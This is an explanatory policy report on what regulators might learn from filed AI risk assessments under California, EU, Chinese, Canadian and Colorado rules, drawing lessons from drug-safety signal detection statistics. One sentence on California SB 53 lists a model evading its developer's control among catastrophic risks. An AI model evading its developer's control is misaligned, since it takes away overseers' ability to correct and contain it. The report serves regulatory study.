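# Can regulators learn anything from thousands of filed AI risk assessments?

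## Filings, incident reports and safety signals

An AI risk assessment is a company's own account of what harm an AI system could do and how the company limits that harm. Companies usually write one before they start using the system. New laws require many companies to write these assessments and to send a public authority either the assessment or some information about it. California's rules took effect on 1 January 2026 and cover, among other things, the use of AI for certain employment-related activities, LexBlog reports. The first submissions are due on 1 April 2028, according to *CCPA Risk Assessment Requirements and Best Practices* (2026), a guide by the law firm Morgan Lewis.

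The California Privacy Protection Agency (2024), which will receive these filings, estimated that the rules it was then proposing would cover about 52,326 businesses. Many of those may never use AI in a way the rules regulate. In draft cost estimates from July 2024, the agency treated the same figure as an upper bound for businesses subject to its requirements on automated decisions (California Privacy Protection Agency, 2024). If only a fifth of them filed, that would still be more than ten thousand businesses.

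A regulator might hope to learn from filed risk assessments which AI systems are failing, how they fail and where a new kind of failure is emerging. It has few other sources. Private companies hold most information about how AI systems perform after release, as Stanford HAI's *Adverse Event Reporting for AI* (2025) points out. But *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) warns that collecting information about AI incidents does not by itself produce learning or reduce risk. That warning is about reports of things that had gone wrong. Risk assessments are less direct evidence of failure, since most of what they describe has not happened.

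### The basic terms

Suppose a supermarket chain buys software that ranks job applicants by their CVs, and its recruiters interview only the people near the top. Before using the software, the chain writes a risk assessment. In it, the chain notes that the software learned from its past hires and might therefore rank people with employment gaps lower, many of them parents or former patients. The chain judges this unlikely and promises that a recruiter will review the rejected applications monthly.

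A filing is whatever part of that assessment, or information about it, reaches the regulator, and it can be far smaller than the assessment. For California filings, the law firm Ogletree Deakins lists, among other items, a designated contact, the period covered and the number of assessments the business conducted or updated. From those three items alone, the regulator would learn that the chain had assessed something, but nothing about career gaps.

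An incident report, called an adverse event report in medicine, describes something that has happened. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) distinguishes four levels at which a risk can materialise. A hazard is a condition of the system, here the tendency to penalise gaps. It becomes a situation when the chain uses the software on real vacancies. If a recruiter then notices that every applicant with a gap is at the bottom of the list, and corrects it before any refusal goes out, that is a near miss, an event that could have caused harm but did not. If the refusals go out, it is a harm event.

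Definitions of an AI incident differ on whether near misses count. Wei and Heim include them. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, written for the intergovernmental organisation OECD, reserve "AI incident" for actual harm and place near misses under "AI hazard". The recruiter's catch would therefore count as an incident only under Wei and Heim's definition. Sidhu and colleagues also list as unsolved the question of how to count repeated failures. If a vendor sells the same ranking software to 300 employers and it fails in the same way at each, that could be one incident or 300.

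Exposure is how much a system is used, in this case the number of applicants it ranks. Forty complaints amount to one in 50 applicants if the software ranked 2,000 people, but one in 50,000 if it ranked two million. A regulator that sees only the number of complaints cannot work out the rate.

A signal is information that suggests a new or changed link between a product and a harm and is strong enough to justify an investigation. The term comes from drug safety. The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module IX* (2017) also counts new aspects of a known link as a signal, such as a change in how often a reaction occurs, how severe it is or whom it affects. For the ranking software, a signal might be a run of complaints from applicants to unrelated employers, all with career gaps and all naming the same vendor. The complaints would not prove that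 the software was at fault, because the employers might have set their own filters. Similarly, the agency's *Signal management* page notes that an illness or another medicine may explain an event reported after taking a drug.

### Predictions and events

A risk assessment is a prediction by an interested party. A supermarket chain assessing its hiring software, for example, has already paid for the software and wants to use it. The chain decides which harms to consider, how likely to call them and how to word them, and no outsider sees what it left out. *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, a 2025 proposal for an AI reporting system by Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, contrasts periodic self-assessment with a report "triggered by a realized event". It argues that the trigger limits the company's discretion and gives the regulator access to the underlying data about risk. Once the software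 has rejected identified applicants on known dates, the chain can still dispute the cause, but it can't choose to report a less damaging harm instead.

Even an honest company can fail to foresee what will happen. Stanford HAI argues that tests before release cannot fully anticipate how a system will behave in real use. The supermarket chain also did not build the software itself, and the vendor may know about weaknesses that the chain does not, or may update the ranking method without telling the chain.

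*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) compared the risks that companies reported to the US securities regulator with AI incidents involving those companies. Companies registered with the regulator must describe their material risks, meaning those a reasonable investor would consider important. The researchers took 1,901 AI incidents from public databases, each involving a company with filings both before and after it, and sorted the incidents and risk statements into the same 24 types of harm. In half the cases, the company had not named the incident's type of harm before it happened and did not name it in the next filing either. Companies had named the type of harm beforehand in 58% of cases where they provided the AI system, and in 24% of cases where they only used someone else's.

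Companies also rarely added anything to their filings about the type of harm after an incident. For 845 of the incidents, companies had named the type of harm in their filings both before and after. In 45% of these, the relevant passage did not change, and in another 44% it changed without adding anything about that type of harm. Companies reported 1.7% of all incidents themselves.

AI risk assessments might well cover harms better than securities filings do. Securities filings serve investors, so a company may leave out a harm that doesn't cost it money, whereas a regulator can ask about such harms directly. Securities filings have improved on this measure, with the share of incidents whose type of harm never appeared falling from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. But a company can also score well by warning of every possible error, which doesn't help anyone find the system at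 fault. Almost half of the valid matches rested on a general sentence about the company's AI as a whole.

Event reports have weaknesses too, starting with the need for somebody to notice the event. An applicant whom the software ranks 900th receives the same refusal as every other rejected applicant, and has no way of knowing that others with career gaps were also refused. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents, and they add that providers may be unable to detect some diffuse harms. The company also often decides whether an event is reportable. Wei and Heim, who reviewed nine safety-critical industries, found that few reporting systems serve both learning and accountability, because the prospect of a fine discourages the candid reporting that learning depends on.

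The best evidence of a harm like the career-gap problem may be the chain's own figures on who ranked where. The regulator could ask for those figures in a risk assessment. Once a company updates its assessment with such measurements after launch, the assessment is no longer purely a prediction, and the case against learning from filings is weaker.

### From filing to action

Six steps lie between the chain's form and a change to the software.

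1. Submission. The company sends its filing. What the form asks for sets a limit on everything afterwards. If it has no field for the product's name, nobody can later group the 300 employers that bought the same software.

2. Coding. Staff or software sort each text into categories, such as the type of system and the type of harm. This takes enough description to sort by, and categories that everyone applies in the same way. For incident reports, Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025), in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, began with 88 candidate criteria and settled on 29, seven of them mandatory. The choice of categories affects the findings. When Allmendinger and colleagues replaced their 24 types of harm with seven broad ones, the share of incidents that never matched a filing fell from 50% to 42%, although the filings were the same.

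3. Detection. An analyst or a program looks for a pattern, such as a harm that turns up with one product more often than with others, or more often than last year. The codes from the previous step must mean the same thing across companies and over time. Duplicates have to go, or one much-reported refusal will look like twenty.

4. Triage. Staff decide which patterns or single reports a person examines first. For this they need from detection a list of manageable length, with some indication of severity. Statistics alone are a poor guide to urgency. The European Medicines Agency keeps a list of inherently serious, often medicine-related conditions, and uses it to pick out reports that deserve attention whatever the statistical criteria say. Its guideline also treats prioritisation as something that continues throughout the process.

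5. Verification. Investigators check whether the pattern is real and whether the product causes it. In drug safety they consider how many cases remain after removing duplicates, how many patients took the medicine, whether the timing fits and whether something else could explain the reaction. For the ranking software they might run the same CVs through it with and without a career gap. They need a specific suspicion from triage, a contact at the company and records that the company has kept.

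6. Decision. The regulator acts or declines to act. For medicines the options run from no further evaluation, through a request for more data or a new study, to revised product information or urgent restrictions. An AI regulator would need the legal power to act and a finding precise enough to say what must change.

If one step drops information, later steps can't recover it without going back to the company. A filing with only a contact and a count of assessments would leave the middle steps with nothing to work with. The regulator could still question a company, but it would have almost no basis for choosing which one.

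### Four things a regulator might learn

The easiest thing for regulators to learn from filings is which companies use which AI systems, and for what. A form that names the product, its purpose and roughly how many people it affects would supply this, and a carelessly written assessment would be nearly as useful here as a good one. The same filings can show how many people are exposed to a system, which incident reports do not. Gailmard and colleagues identify missing usage data as an unresolved problem for AI incident reporting. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that the information developers give to governments include usage trends and statistics.

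Filings can also show which hazards companies recognise, or at least are willing to put in writing. If 280 of the 300 employers mention sex discrimination and four mention career gaps, the regulator learns where its guidance is thin, but not whether sex discrimination is the more common failure. In the securities filings that Allmendinger and colleagues studied, companies had named the type of harm for 67% of system failures, such as errors and security breaches. For harms to society at large, such as disinformation or the concentration of power, the figure was 2%, although the databases held 169 of these incidents. Anyone counting mentions in the filings alone would have thought such harms negligible. A rise in mentions of a hazard may also reflect attention to it more than its frequency. Mentions of many types of risk rose together after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, which the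 researchers attribute to a shared shock.

A regulator can tell which companies did poor work only if someone who knows what a good assessment contains reads each one. An assessment of hiring software that never mentions discrimination, for example, is clearly poor. But this judgment is about the document and doesn't establish how safe the software is. A careful employer that lists twelve hazards with test results gives the regulator more to object to than one that lists two, even though its software may well be safer.

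To learn which systems are causing harm, a regulator needs incident reports, the names of the products involved and some measure of exposure. Filed assessments contain predictions, which can't replace incident reports but can make them easier to interpret. If the supermarket chain called the career-gap problem unlikely and complaints about it then arrive, the regulator has reason to look again at the chain's other assessments. If complaints describe a harm that none of the 300 employers foresaw, the regulator may have found a new kind of failure, which it could not have recognised as new without the assessments.

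Another argument for compulsory assessments is that writing them may make companies more careful, even if nobody reads them. Kolt and colleagues treat better safety practice among developers and better visibility for governments as separate goals of reporting. The supermarket chain might discover the career-gap problem while drafting its assessment and fix it without the regulator ever hearing of it. Allmendinger and colleagues think that once a company includes a risk in its filings, it may also include it in its internal risk management. But the improvements they describe had other causes. Meta, for instance, shut down Facebook's face recognition eight months after a court approved a $650 million privacy settlement. Researchers could test whether assessments make companies more careful by comparing their conduct before and after the duty began, without measuring what the regulator learned.

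## What AI laws require companies to send to regulators

Laws that require AI risk assessments differ most in how much of the assessment a regulator receives. California's privacy agency will get a short form from each business. In the European Union, some users of high-risk AI will have to send a completed questionnaire, and China's internet regulator receives a self-assessment with test results. The table lists the main duties as of December 2026. None of these filings records harm to actual people, so regulators can't learn from them alone which systems are causing harm.

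| Duty | Who files | How many | When | What the regulator receives | What it can learn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California privacy rules | Businesses that process personal information in any of six risky ways | At most 52,326 in California, plus firms from other states | By 1 April 2028, then by 1 April after any year with an assessment | Contact, counts of assessments, categories of data, attestation | Which companies report automated decisions, but not which systems they use |
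| EU AI Act, impact assessment | Public bodies, private providers of public services, lenders, life and health insurers | Unknown | At first use, from 2 December 2027 | Completed questionnaire on use, people affected, risks and safeguards | Who uses what, which hazards they recognise, whose assessment is poor |
| EU AI Act, registration | Providers of listed high-risk systems, and public authorities that use them | Unknown | Before sale or use, from 2 December 2027 | Product name, purpose and basic logic; public authorities add a summary of their impact assessment | Which systems are on sale and which public authorities use them |
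| California SB 53 | Developers of the most powerful models with revenue above $500 million | A handful | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | Summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | Which hazards developers recognise, and in part whose work is poor |
| China, generative AI | Public services able to influence public opinion | 346 services by March 2025 | Before launch | Security self-assessment and test results | Who offers what, which hazards they tested for |
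| Canada, Algorithmic Impact Assessment | Federal departments, not companies | A few dozen | Before use | Answers to a fixed questionnaire, which departments also publish | Who uses what, which hazards they recognise, whose assessment is poor |

### California's privacy rules

In California, the duty to assess depends on what a business does with personal information, whether or not it uses AI. The California Privacy Protection Agency (CPPA) wrote the rules. It voted in September 2025 to go by "CalPrivacy", as the Future of Privacy Forum's *CCPA Regulations Issue Brief* (2025) notes. The official text, CPPA's *California Consumer Privacy Act Regulations* (2026), lists six activities that require an assessment:

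- selling or sharing personal information
- processing sensitive personal information
- using automated technology for a significant decision about a person
- inferring traits such as aptitude or health from systematic observation of applicants, students or workers
- inferring such traits from a person's presence in a sensitive location, such as a clinic
- processing personal information to train certain technologies, such as facial recognition

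A data broker that uses no AI may therefore file the same form as a lender that automates its loan decisions.

The supermarket chain with the hiring software might not have to report it as automated decision-making. The rules cover technology that makes a decision without human involvement. A person counts as involved if they know how to interpret the output, review it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. Nobody at the chain looks at low-ranked applicants before they are rejected, which suggests that the software decides. But the chain could point to its monthly review of rejected applications and argue that a recruiter makes the final decision. The privacy advocacy group EPIC (2025) objected that the definition leaves out tools that assist people without fully replacing them, although people tend to over-rely on such tools. The agency replied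 to comments on scope that it wanted to start with higher-risk uses and might revisit the definition.

For assessments conducted in 2026 and 2027, a business must send the agency the following by 1 April 2028, a date that Alston & Bird (2026) still gave in an advisory that August:

- its name, and a contact's name, phone number and email address
- the months that the filing covers
- the number of assessments it conducted or updated, in total and for each of the six activities
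- whether those assessments involved each of 22 categories of personal and sensitive personal information
- an attestation, under penalty of perjury, that it conducted the assessments and that the information is correct
- the name and title of the executive who submits the filing, and the date

If the chain does treat its software as automated decision-making, and also assesses its sale of loyalty-card data, it would report two assessments and answer yes for several categories of data. The agency could not tell that the automated decision concerned hiring, because decisions about loans, housing, education and healthcare fall under the same heading. It also could not tell which categories of data belonged to which assessment. The form has no field for the product, the vendor, the number of people affected, the possible harms or the safeguards.

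The counts are also hard to compare. A business may write a single assessment for a set of similar activities that pose similar risks, so one employer might report one assessment while another using the same software reports five. A large number may just mean that a company splits its paperwork into more assessments. Some businesses complained during the rulemaking that one assessment can cover several activities and one activity can appear in several assessments.

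Filings will also arrive late. If the chain assessed its software in January 2026, the agency might not learn of it for 27 months. A business must update an assessment within 45 days of a material change, which may include numerous consumer complaints about privacy risks. A cluster of such updates among employers would be a useful warning. But a business reports the number of assessments "conducted or updated" without having to separate the two, and gives no reason for an update, so the agency would see only a somewhat higher count the following April.

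Legal summaries disagree about what businesses must file. Mondaq's *CPPA Adopts ADMT Cybersecurity and Risk Assessment Regulations* says companies must submit the assessments themselves. The law firm Wiley's *California Finalizes Pivotal CCPA Regulations on AI Cyber Audits and Risk Governance* describes an attestation with a summary of the assessment information. A National Law Review article about the May 2025 draft mentions only an attestation and a point of contact. The final text requires more than that article mentions, including the counts and categories of data, but does not require businesses to summarise their findings.

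#### Full reports on request

The agency or the state's attorney general can demand the full risk assessment reports at any time, and the business then has 30 calendar days to send them. The CPPA requires these reports to state a specific purpose for the processing, and a phrase like "to improve our services" is too generic. The reports must also give the approximate number of people whose data the business plans to process, the safeguards, and the names of those who approved the assessment. For automated decisions, a report must explain the technology's logic, including its assumptions or limitations, and how the business will use the output. The number of people would give the agency a rough measure of exposure, which the annual form does not provide.

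But even a full report need not describe the harms. A business must identify the benefits of the processing and its negative impacts on privacy, which can include discrimination and lost economic opportunities, but it does not have to include the benefits or the impacts in the report. The agency removed that requirement "to simplify implementation for businesses at this time", according to CPPA's *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest*. It also removed the requirements to explain how each safeguard addresses a harm and to identify certain evaluations of automated decision-making. The supermarket chain could consider the career-gap problem, judge it unlikely and send a complete report that never mentions it. The agency might still notice a hint of the problem in the account of the software's limitations, or in a safeguard such as the monthly review.

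The reports may also leave out the vendor's name. A business must list the names "or categories" of the service providers and other parties that receive the data, so 300 employers could all write "recruitment software provider". A separate rule requires a company that supplies decision-making technology trained on personal information to give its customers the facts they need for their own assessments. Employers may learn more from this, but the supplier doesn't send those facts to the agency.

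A commenter objected that by leaving the risks and benefits out of the report, the agency was making it harder for itself to see what could go wrong. CPPA's *FSOR Appendix B*, which collects comments on the revised draft and the agency's replies, records the response that the report provides the necessary information and that the agency can enforce the law against businesses that don't comply. This response holds for a business that conducted no assessment, but it is less convincing for one that conducted a bad assessment, because a reader of the report cannot see which harms the business considered or how it weighed them.

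#### How many businesses will file

The agency's count of 52,326 consists of 24,667 firms that meet a revenue threshold of $28 million and 27,659 that the privacy law covers on other grounds, according to CPPA's *Economic and Fiscal Impact Statement*. Only firms that carry out one of the six activities must file. The count excludes companies based in other states, though the law can cover them too.

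### Why California dropped abridged assessments

Earlier drafts would have required businesses to send the agency much more. CPPA's *Risk Assessment Regulations* summarises the March 2024 draft, under which a business would have filed an abridged version of each new or updated assessment every year, and an unabridged one within 10 business days of a request. The formal proposal of November 2024 kept the abridged versions, which would have included a plain-language explanation of the purpose of the processing and the safeguards. The agency removed the abridged versions from the proposal in May 2025. Its board adopted the revised rules that July, and the state's Office of Administrative Law approved them on 22 September 2025, according to CPPA.

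CPPA said it chose the shorter form mainly to reduce the workload for businesses. Commenters had asked it to cut the time and resources that a submission would take, and it concluded that the shorter form would still serve its purposes. Staff can use the contact details to link a filing to a business, and the counts and categories of data to see which activities lead to more assessments and where businesses might need guidance. The counts and categories also go into a public report summarising the filings, which the privacy law requires the agency to publish. These are reasonable uses of a short form, but they do not include detecting failures.

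The same round of revisions also narrowed the rules in other ways, for instance by deleting the definition of artificial intelligence and excluding tools that only help a person decide. The agency estimated that the narrower rules would cost businesses $4.835 billion over ten years instead of $9.725 billion, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Privacy Regulator Finalizes Automated Decisionmaking, Cybersecurity, and Risk Assessment Regulations* (2025). Those figures cover the whole package, including cybersecurity audits, so they don't isolate what the abridged assessments would have cost. Privacy World's *Revised Draft California Privacy Regulations Lessen Impact on Business* (2025) adds that the revisions addressed possible constitutional problems with the risk assessment requirements.

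Critics of the change told CPPA it would receive too little information to judge whether assessments were adequate, and very little to put in its public report. They asked it to restore the November 2024 version and to make at least the abridged assessments public. CPPA replied that it could still request full reports and that the annual information was enough for its reporting and other functions.

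Supporters of the change argued that abridged assessments would have exposed confidential business information and forced companies to write two versions of the same document. They also predicted "an unmanageably large amount of information" for the agency to process and keep. That worry is fair, given that the agency budgeted $129,035 in ongoing costs for filings and consumer complaints together. Other businesses objected even to the shorter form. Some saw no use in filing the categories of data, which companies already disclose in their privacy notices. Another commenter warned that mandatory filing might lead businesses to write assessments to protect themselves legally, and so reduce privacy protection.

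This last objection matters most for what regulators can learn. If companies write less candidly when they expect a regulator to read the result, longer filings add text without adding proportionally more information. A company that keeps the full report in its own files has less reason to be guarded, although it knows the agency can ask for the report at any time. Nobody can measure this effect in California yet, because no business has had to file.

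The agency could still use the short form to decide which businesses to ask for full reports. If it received complaints about hiring software, it could request full reports from every business that had reported at least one assessment under automated decisions, and would have them within a month. It could also request a random sample each year to learn how good the assessments are without reading them all. Both methods depend on the agency choosing to use its power. Only the random sample could reveal a new kind of failure that nobody has complained about, and only if the reports described it.

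Commenters and the agency also disagreed about what should follow from an assessment. The earlier draft prohibited processing whose risks to privacy outweighed its benefits. The final rules use the privacy law's wording, which makes restricting or prohibiting such processing the "goal" of an assessment. In comments that June, EPIC (2025) argued that the rules should direct businesses to restrict or prohibit it outright. Others wanted the agency to have a formal way to challenge a company's weighing of risks and benefits. The agency declined, saying it already had enforcement authority. But a regulator that disagrees with an employer's judgment about career gaps may find it harder to enforce a goal than a prohibition.

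### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's 2024 AI Act treats certain uses of AI as high-risk, including hiring, credit scoring and access to public benefits. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026). These duties now begin on 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery or medical devices.

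Article 27 of the Act requires some organisations to conduct a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use a high-risk system. They must describe how they will use it, for how long and how often, which groups it may affect and what specific harms those groups could suffer. They must also set out how people will oversee the system and what they will do if harm occurs. They then notify a national authority of the results and attach a completed template. The AI Office, the European Commission's body for AI, must design the template as a questionnaire with an automated tool to help organisations fill it in.

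An authority would learn far more from this questionnaire than California's agency will from its annual form. It could count how many public employers mention career gaps and judge whether an assessment omits an obvious harm. It could only partly judge exposure, because the Act requires the period and frequency of use but not the number of people affected. Much will also depend on how the template is worded. Answers chosen from a fixed list of harms are easy to count but may miss harms not on the list, while free text can reveal unexpected harms but takes more work to code.

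But the supermarket chain would not have to file one, even though hiring is a high-risk use. The duty applies only to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI to assess creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. A city government that bought the same ranking software would have to file, so the authority might learn about the software from a small and unusual group of its users.

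Registration fills part of this gap. The software's provider must enter it in an EU database before selling it, giving its trade name, its intended purpose, a short description of its data and operating logic, and the countries where it is available. Public authorities that use the software must also register, linking to the provider's entry and summarising the findings of their impact assessment. Most of the database will be public. An official investigating complaints could identify the product and its public users, but would have to ask the provider for a list of private customers. Entries for policing, migration and border control go into a restricted section, and providers register software for critical infrastructure at national level.

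The notifications themselves go to authorities in 27 countries. If ten public employers in ten countries described the same weakness, each authority might have only one filing about it. The shared database could bring those filings together if its summaries are detailed enough to mention the weakness.

### Frontier AI developers

A few US states regulate frontier developers, the companies that train the most powerful general-purpose models. The main duties in California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, have annual revenue above $500 million. Only a handful of companies meet both conditions.

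California's SB 53 requires these developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they set. A risk is catastrophic if it could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident, and involves certain causes, such as a model helping to build a biological weapon or evading its developer's control. Internal use matters because a company may run a model for months before releasing it, and outsiders can't examine it during that time. The summaries are exempt from public records requests, but developers must publish separate reports when they release new models.

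The law prescribes no standard fields for the summaries, and each developer decides what to leave out. Even with standard fields, there would be too few summaries for useful statistics. Specialists could more realistically read every summary and compare it with the same developer's previous one. If a developer described a risk as well controlled in March and dropped that statement in June, they could ask why. The main limitation is that the full assessments can run to a hundred pages or more, and a reader who sees only a short summary can't check how the developer reached its conclusion.

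New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes a similar approach. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 and creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Illinois SB 315 targets the same small group of developers. Several states may therefore collect information about the same models. This could let them check one account against another, but they would learn about few additional systems.

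### China, Canada and Colorado

China has required filings for longer than the other jurisdictions here. Since March 2022, companies whose recommendation algorithms can influence public opinion have had to register them with the Cyberspace Administration of China within ten working days of launching the service. They give the algorithm's type and field of use and attach a self-assessment report. The regulator publishes a short entry but not the self-assessment. China added a stricter process for public generative AI services in 2023, and the administration had registered 346 of them by 31 March 2025.

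The generative AI filings include measurements. *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service* (2024), a technical document from China's cybersecurity standards committee, lists 31 risks in five groups, including discrimination and content that violates "core socialist values". People must check the model's answers to at least 1,000 test questions and find at least 90% of them acceptable. A regulator can therefore see how a model performed as well as what its maker expected. But every successful applicant reports at least 90%, so the results may not distinguish good systems from mediocre ones very well. The company also runs these tests itself, before launch. Many of the listed risks concern political control of content, and results on those risks give an official little information about a flaw like the career-gap problem.

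Canada's federal government publishes its AI risk assessments. Under the Directive on Automated Decision-Making, departments must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before they use an automated decision system. The questionnaire has 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation, and the answers produce a score that places the system at one of four impact levels. Higher levels bring stricter requirements, such as more human involvement. Because all departments answer the same questions, outsiders can compare them. However, departments have published only a few dozen assessments, and private companies have no equivalent duty. A bill that would have regulated high-impact commercial systems lapsed in January 2025.

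Colorado's AI Act, as passed in 2024, would have required companies that used AI for consequential decisions, such as hiring or lending, to write impact assessments and keep them for at least three years. They would have had to give the assessments to the attorney general only if asked, and then within 90 days. A company that discovered that its system had caused algorithmic discrimination would have had to notify the attorney general within 90 days without being asked. Developers would have had to disclose known risks of such discrimination. The legislature later postponed the start from February to June 2026 while it continued to debate the contents, so the 2024 text is better treated as an example of a design than as a guide to current duties. The attorney general would not have had a list of companies that had conducted assessments, as in California, but the notices could have shown whose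 assessment to request. If a company never noticed the discrimination, the attorney general would have needed a developer's disclosure, a complaint or some other lead.

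## How drug regulators find signals in millions of reports

Drug regulators already have a problem that AI regulators will soon face. They receive huge numbers of reports, mostly from companies, and a few of these point to a danger that nobody has recognised. Regulators have collected these reports since the 1960s, and researchers have measured how well the methods for searching them work. Unlike most risk assessments, the reports describe events that have already happened.

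### Reports and a shared vocabulary

A spontaneous report is an unsolicited account from someone who suspects that a medicine harmed a patient. Patients, carers, health professionals and manufacturers can all send one (Balendran, Benchoufi and colleagues, 2024, *Algorithmovigilance, lessons from pharmacovigilance*). The report describes the patient, the suspected drug and its dose, the reaction, and any other medicines the patient took. The reporter does not have to prove that the drug caused the reaction.

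In Europe the reports go into EudraVigilance, a database run by the European Medicines Agency. Companies sent 86% of the 1.77 million reports received in 2025, according to the agency's *2025 Annual Report on EudraVigilance* (2026). Much of what they send is information from doctors and patients that companies must pass on, within 15 days if the reaction is serious.

Before regulators can count reports of a reaction, those reports have to be filed under the same name. One patient writes that she felt queasy, another that he felt sick, and a doctor writes "nausea". The Medical Dictionary for Regulatory Activities (MedDRA) groups such wordings in a hierarchy of five levels. "Feeling queasy" is an entry at the lowest level and belongs to the preferred term "nausea", which belongs to broader groups up to "gastrointestinal disorders". The dictionary exists in many languages, so a Portuguese report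 and a Finnish one can be coded under the same term.

Regulators' counts depend on how broadly they group reactions. "Gastrointestinal disorders" would combine nausea with internal bleeding, while the lowest level would split reports of one reaction among many phrases. The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module IX Addendum I* (2017) recommends preferred terms, one step above the lowest level, because they performed well in tests. It also allows staff to merge two terms if a doctor could not reasonably decide which one applied to a single patient.

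Even with a common dictionary, the data need a lot of cleaning. In 2025 the European Medicines Agency assessed 202,820 pairs of possible duplicates and corrected the coding of medicines in 66,150 reports.

### The two-by-two table

The database doesn't record how many people take each drug, so regulators can't turn counts of reports into rates. Instead, they look for disproportionality, where a reaction makes up a larger share of one drug's reports than of other drugs' reports.

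Suppose a database holds 100,000 reports, 1,000 of them about drug A. Pancreatitis, inflammation of the pancreas, appears in 30 of those 1,000 reports and in 200 of the other 99,000.

| | Pancreatitis | Other reactions only | All reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug A | a = 30 | b = 970 | 1,000 |
| All other drugs | c = 200 | d = 98,800 | 99,000 |

The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) divides one share by the other. Pancreatitis makes up 3% of the reports for drug A and about 0.2% of the rest:

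PRR = (30 ÷ 1,000) ÷ (200 ÷ 99,000) ≈ 14.9

The reporting odds ratio (ROR) uses odds instead of shares, so it compares 30 to 970 with 200 to 98,800:

ROR = (30 × 98,800) ÷ (970 × 200) ≈ 15.3

The two measures are close because pancreatitis is rare in both rows. If drug A were unrelated to pancreatitis, both measures would be around 1.

Some of the 30 reports could be due to chance, so analysts calculate a 95% confidence interval. They take the natural logarithm of the ROR, add and subtract 1.96 × √(1/a + 1/b + 1/c + 1/d), and convert the results back. Here the square root is about 0.198 and the interval runs from 10.4 to 22.5. Most of the uncertainty comes from the smallest cell, because 1/30 makes up about 85% of the sum under the root.

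Analysts then apply a rule to choose which drug-reaction pairs deserve attention. A common rule, which the European Medicines Agency has used, requires at least three reports and a lower bound above 1. Drug A easily meets both conditions. A pair that meets them is called a "signal of disproportionate reporting". This is a statistical finding and not yet a signal in the full sense, because nobody has reviewed the patients' cases.

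The table contains only people about whom somebody sent a report, so an ROR of 15 does not mean that people who take drug A are 15 times as likely to get pancreatitis. The ratio is misleading if people report some combinations of drug and reaction more readily than others. However, the European Medicines Agency cites research in which drugs with higher ratios also tended to show higher relative risks in epidemiological studies. The agency therefore warns against requiring a lower bound well above 1, because that could hide reactions that a drug makes only somewhat more common. It prefers to limit false alarms by requiring more reports.

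### Estimates from a few reports

Suppose drug B has only 20 reports in the same database, and one of them mentions pancreatitis. Its ROR is about 22.9, higher than drug A's, with an interval from 3.1 to 172. Without the minimum of three reports, this single report would produce a statistical signal. A database with thousands of drugs and thousands of reactions contains many such coincidences.

Regulators can deal with this by shrinking the estimate, which means pulling it towards "no association" when there is little data. The Information Component, which the Uppsala Monitoring Centre uses for the World Health Organization's global database, starts from the number of reports to expect if drug and reaction were unrelated. For drug A, that is 1,000 × 230 ÷ 100,000 = 2.3 reports of pancreatitis. *Safety of SGLT2 Inhibitors*, a study of a group of diabetes drugs, gives the usual formula:

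IC = log₂ [(observed + 0.5) ÷ (expected + 0.5)]

An IC of 0 means that the number of reports matches expectation, and each additional point means a doubling relative to expectation. Drug A has an IC of about 3.4, since 30.5 ÷ 2.8 is 10.9. Drug B has one report against an expected 0.046, a raw ratio of almost 22. Adding 0.5 to both numbers reduces the ratio to 2.7 and gives an IC of about 1.5. The study's formula gives a lower bound of 2.8 for drug A and −2.3 for drug B. The usual rule requires a lower bound above 0, so only drug A counts as a signal.

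The empirical Bayes method uses the database to determine how strongly to shrink. It first estimates how the ratios vary across all pairs of drug and reaction. It then treats each pair as a draw from that distribution and combines the pair's own ratio with the typical value. The typical value dominates when there is only one report and hardly matters when there are several hundred. The resulting score is the empirical Bayes geometric mean. *Real-world pharmacovigilance of drug-related bone metabolism disorders* required the score's lower bound to exceed 2, and describes both shrinkage methods as more conservative than the ROR and PRR when data are sparse. As a result, a real but rare reaction may not stand out until several more cases are reported.

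### How often the methods are right

Researchers test these methods on side effects that are already known. *Validation of statistical signal detection procedures in eudravigilance post-authorization data* (2010), a European Medicines Agency study led by Yolanda Alvarez, tested whether the PRR would have found problems sooner than the agency's usual methods did. It used 405 medically important reactions added to the official information on 191 products between September 2003 and March 2007. The PRR would have found 54% of them earlier, by an average of almost two and a half years. It would have found another 20% later, and it missed 27% during the study period.

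Staff would have had to assess 1,561 statistical signals to gain this early warning, or about seven for each reaction found sooner. That seems worthwhile for medically important reactions. But the test covers only reactions that somebody eventually found, so it can't measure how many were never noticed. The team concluded that the statistics should supplement the established methods rather than replace them.

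Khouri, Nguyen and colleagues (2021), in *Leveraging the Variability of Pharmacovigilance Disproportionality Analyses to Improve Signal Detection Performances*, also measured false alarms. Using more than 21 million reports in the World Health Organization's database, they tested 165 drug-reaction pairs in which the drug causes the reaction and 234 in which it does not. In their basic analysis, the reporting odds ratio (ROR) missed 36% of the real pairs and flagged 7% of the false ones. The Information Component gave almost identical results.

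Even a 7% error rate can produce mostly false flags, because a regulator screens many more harmless pairs than harmful ones. If 100 out of 10,000 pairs were harmful, the same error rates would produce about 64 correct flags and about 720 false ones, so only about one flag in twelve would be right.

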